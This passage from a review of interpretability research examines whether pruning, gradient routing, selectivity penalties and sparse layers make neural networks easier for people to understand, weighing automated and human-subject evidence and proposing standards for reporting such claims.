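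The penalty for gradient routing is much smaller. For the Wikipedia model, Shilov and colleagues put it at about 5% to 6% of the training computation. In the children's stories test, Roland and colleagues' model scored 0.94 on the general material, against 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. Excluding a subject from the training data is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee if the labels are good, but a developer who wants five versions of a model must train five models. Routing produces all five in one training run, including a version that keeps the subject for users who need it.

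The methods that need less compute require developers to name each concept before training and label at least some examples of it. A concept without a reserved place will be as scattered as in any other network. Adding or changing concepts requires another training run, whereas Circuit Condensation can target a new behaviour in a finished model within hours.

Knowing where a network stores a subject also doesn't make that knowledge readable. The 80 neurons per layer reserved for virology could be as hard to interpret as any others, and developers can remove them without understanding them. People can sometimes follow parts of weight-sparse models step by step, but their training doesn't fix in advance where each concept goes. Routing a subject into a region with few connections would test whether one network can have both a known location for the subject and parts that people can follow.

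## Whether people understand the cleaner networks better

Most of the evidence for cleaner networks so far is a lower count of something, such as edges, heads or links between tokens. These counts are useful only if people understand a network better when the counts are lower. Researchers have tested this mainly on image classifiers, and lower counts often did not go with better understanding.

### Pruned networks and readable units

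In *Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks Through Compression*, an early paper on this idea, Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2017) removed filters with visually similar functions from image networks and described the smaller networks as more interpretable to humans. But removing duplicates doesn't guarantee that people understand the remaining filters.

Frankle and Bau (2019) tested the idea in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* using network dissection, a method that relies on images whose pixels are labelled with concepts such as colours, textures, objects and scenes. For each unit, the method marks where the activation is in its top 0.5% and compares those regions with the labelled ones. The score for a concept is the area where the two overlap divided by the total area covered by at least one of them. Frankle and Bau called a unit interpretable if it scored above 0.05 for some concept. This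 threshold is lenient, because two regions of equal size reach it when they share just under a tenth of their area. The test is also too strict in one respect, because it doesn't count a unit that detects a concept missing from the labels.

Researchers pruned ResNet-50 by repeatedly removing 20% of the remaining weights, resetting the rest to their values from early in training, and retraining. All 2,048 units in the last group of layers stayed in place. The number of interpretable units hardly changed until fewer than 16.8% of the weights remained, when accuracy also began to fall. The number of distinct concepts they detected held steady too. This suggests that pruning did not remove duplicate detectors, since that would have left fewer units covering the same concepts.

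The labels of individual units changed more than the totals. After pruning removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still detected the same concept. This means only about 56% of the original labels still applied, so the pruned network's labels would be an unreliable guide to the original network. Retraining almost from the start may have caused some of these changes.

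Later studies have mostly agreed that pruning does little to make single units easier to interpret. Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, pruned another classifier, GoogLeNet, in three ways. They measured interpretability with an automatic score that simulates how well a person could sort new images after seeing some that activate a unit strongly or weakly. The score's correlation with the share of weights removed was only 0.092. Some networks pruned without retraining still scored high, although their accuracy was about 0.1%, which is what guessing among 1,000 classes would give. A unit can respond consistently to a colour, for example, even if the network classifies images no better than chance.

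### Separating pruning from retraining

Pruned networks usually need further training to recover their accuracy, and this training can change interpretability scores by itself. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) therefore compares pruned vision transformers with unpruned copies given the same further training. The table shows the results for one model, DeiT-III. Modularity measures how much more cleanly the weights split into groups than shuffled weights would. The second row shows how well important units distinguish one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

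| Measure | Original | Retrained only | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity of the weights | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Class separation by units | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Nodes in a typical class circuit | 15.0% | slightly more | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Accuracy kept after ablating a random 10% of nodes | 76% | 74% | 50% | 2% |

The second column shows that retraining made the units less selective, and that pruning reversed a little of this loss. Comparing only the original with the 70% pruned model would make pruning look like the cause.

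The circuits of pruned models contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. They had slightly more nodes than the original's circuits, and nodes are what a reader has to interpret. The last row suggests that pruning also removed much of the model's spare capacity, since random damage hurt the pruned models far more. A network can thus become less redundant without becoming simpler. This fragility may also have made the measured circuits larger, because finding a circuit involves ablating everything else. When Zhang used a different replacement for the ablated nodes, the circuits of one 90% pruned model were no longer clearly larger than the original's, nor were they clearly smaller.

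Pruning can also improve an interpretability score simply by making a model more fragile. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) reports that moderate pruning of a small classifier made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels behind a decision, more focused and more faithful. A common test of these maps deletes the highlighted pixels and measures how fast the model's confidence falls. Confidence fell faster in Zhang's pruned models, which would normally indicate a better map, but it also fell faster when the pixels were deleted in random order. The map's advantage over random order shrank from 0.18 in the original model to 0.01 at 90% pruning. A comparison with random deletion would help show whether the gains in the smaller classifier are real.

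### Training neurons to be easier to label

Instead of pruning, one can train neurons to respond to a single class, which makes them easy to name. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, did this, and also trained networks to have less selective neurons. They measured selectivity as

(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (sum of the two).

A neuron with an average activation of 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. A neuron that responds only to cats scores 1. They then trained image classifiers to minimise

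classification loss − α × average selectivity,

so a positive α encourages selective neurons and a negative α discourages them. They used training instead of ablation because redundancy can make ablation misleading.

In ResNet18, trained on the small photographs in Tiny ImageNet, an α of −1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. In a second network, trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only 2%.

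Penalizing selectivity in individual neurons might only move it into combinations of neurons. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combination. Even that combination became less selective as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where its selectivity hardly changed. So the penalty removed some selectivity, but it may have only spread the rest across neurons.

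The experiments show that a classifier can do well without easily labelled neurons, so an easily labelled neuron's importance needs to be tested separately. They don't show that ordinary networks ignore their selective neurons, because a network trained with the penalty may have learned a different solution.

The original study used only clean images. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) qualified its results by testing altered ones. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) summarises this follow-up as finding that less selective networks coped better with natural changes to the images, while more selective ones could be more robust to attacks that use the network's gradients.

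The importance of selective neurons also changes during training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in the early and middle layers rises sharply in the first few epochs and then subsides. Ablating the selective neurons did much more damage in those epochs than later. On this account, many of the neurons that are easiest to label in a finished network are left over from an early stage of learning.

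### Automatic scores on random networks

Checking thousands of features by hand is impractical, so researchers often use automatic scores like the one Zhang and Wang used, which measure how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature fires. A useful score should be higher for a trained network than for an untrained one.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 entries per autoencoder, then used it to judge whether marked words in new texts were ones on which the entry had fired. The scores for these judgments overlapped across the layers for trained and random weights in the largest model, but were higher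 for trained weights in small models.

One control kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores fell almost to chance, so they do depend on some kind of structure. In a random network with fixed token vectors, that structure can come from the text. The word "dog" starts with the same vector each time, and random layers preserve some of the similarity between its occurrences. An autoencoder can then learn an entry that fires on "dog", and the description "fires on the word dog" will predict well when that entry fires.

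Heap and colleagues looked for a difference by measuring how widely each entry's activation was spread across different tokens. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random models, they still mostly responded to one or a few tokens. This is only a rough measure of abstraction, since an entry that fired on unrelated words would also score high.

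Given these results, a high average score is weak evidence that autoencoders find meaningful features in trained models, though they may still find some. If further training raised a model's automatic score, the reason might just be that the new features were tied to single words, which made them easier to describe.

### What people can point to and describe

Tests with human participants can also be flawed. In an older design, participants see some images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then pick which of two new images also activates it strongly. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (May 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues repeated this test but replaced the strongly activating images with ones that carried almost no information about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer,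 apparently by ruling out the wrong answer.

Comparing the scores with these baselines reverses the ranking of the two models. In an earlier study, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer, which is about 23 and 26 points above the respective baselines. The automatic score that von Rad and Seuffert used imitates the same kind of choice, so its baselines may also differ between models.

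Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two tasks. For localisability, participants study a feature's most activating images, with heatmaps of where it fires, and then click where they expect it to fire in a new image. A click on a point with the feature's mean activation scores 50, and a click on the strongest point scores 100. If the mean lies at the 70th percentile of the heatmap, a click at the 85th is halfway to the top and scores 75. For semanticity, participants describe the feature in their own words, and the researchers measure how well the description fits the images and how closely different people's descriptions agree.

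The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 participants on six vision transformers. Two had been trained on labelled images, and four were foundation models, which are trained more broadly for use in many tasks.

| Model | Type | Localisability | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
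| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People understood the features of the supervised ViT-B best, although the foundation models scored higher on standard image classification. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though they located its features least accurately and described them least consistently.

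The features came from sparse autoencoders that all kept 38 entries active for each image patch, so the six models were equally sparse by the usual count. Their localisability still differed by 15 points. The human scores tracked whether a feature fired in a small region of the image or over a wide area (a rank correlation of 0.91 with localisability). This result is promising but not established, since it rests on only six models, and the study didn't test whether training for compact features would help.

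### Tests before and after sparsifying

None of those comparisons used the same network before and after it was made sparser. The closest test is by Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They kept a trained network's features and replaced only its final layer, which scores each class with a weighted sum of those features. They penalized the absolute size of the new layer's weights, which set most of them to exactly zero. On ImageNet, each class then used about 20 to 30 of the 2,048 features.

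The table gives the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 with each kind of final layer.

| Features available | Dense final layer | Sparse final layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Only the ten with the largest weights for each class | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| All except those ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

The dense layer is highly redundant, since it keeps most of its accuracy without the features it weights most heavily. An explanation that lists only those features therefore leaves out much of what determines the decision. Training the sparse layer does not remove this redundancy, because the other features still carry the information even though the layer no longer uses them.

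Wong and colleagues then tested whether online workers could predict the model's behavior. Each worker saw five features that the layer used for some class, with their weights but without the class name, and picked which of three images the model would score highest for that class. Over 1,000 tasks for each layer, workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing gives 33.3%. The main reason for the gap is probably that five features make up a much larger share of the sparse layer's evidence than of the dense layer's. This larger share is also a real advantage, because people can only examine a few features at a time.

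The sparse layer also helped workers find faults. They could name the pattern that activated a feature in 20% more cases. In another task, they matched misclassified images to the feature behind the mistake 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. This shows that the features were meaningful, but not that sparsity helped, because the task had no dense layer for comparison.

One fault found in a sparse network also existed in the original, though its effect was weaker there. The researchers examined a toxic-comment classifier that its developers had trained to be less biased. The sparse version treated words for religions and other identities as evidence that a comment was harmless. Adding "christianity" to toxic comments changed the verdict to non-toxic 74.4% of the time in the sparse version and 62.2% in the original.

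In *Less is More*, Weber, Merkle and colleagues (2023) ran a pre-study and two experiments on explanations from image networks pruned to different degrees. People rated explanations from moderately pruned networks above those from the unpruned one. These ratings measure preference and don't establish that people could predict the network better, since the DINOv2 results show that people can feel sure about features they misunderstand.

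No published study seems to have tested whether people, or language models acting as explainers, are better at predicting a network's behavior or finding its faults after the whole network has been made sparse than before. Gao and colleagues used a sparse circuit to predict a mistake on long nested lists, but they had no comparison group try the same with a dense circuit. The claim that people will better understand the results of Circuit Condensation and sparse attention training is still untested.

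### What a claim of "more interpretable" should report

The most direct evidence would come from asking people to predict a model's answers on new inputs, including some it gets wrong. Without those mistakes, people can score well just by giving the right answers themselves. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which one group sees an explanation, another sees none, and a third sees an uninformative one. Each person then predicts the model's answers on seven new images. The uninformative explanation serves as a control, because extra material can change how people guess even if it contains no information about the model.

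To apply this to further training, researchers would need explanations from three networks: the original, the retrained one, and a copy given the same amount of further training without pressure towards sparsity. Participants should have the same time and see the same amount of material for each. Researchers could use the same comparison to test how well participants find faults, planting a flaw themselves so that they can check the answers.

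Alongside these results, a report should give

- the size of the circuit in units a person has to read, as well as in weights or edges
- how well the circuit or explanation reproduces the network's behaviour
- any automatic score next to the score for a network with random weights
- participants' accuracy separately from their confidence
- what the retrained network lost in accuracy on its other tasks.

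If the aim is to learn about the original network, researchers should also ask participants who studied the retrained one to predict what the original will do, and compare their accuracy with that of participants who studied the original directly.
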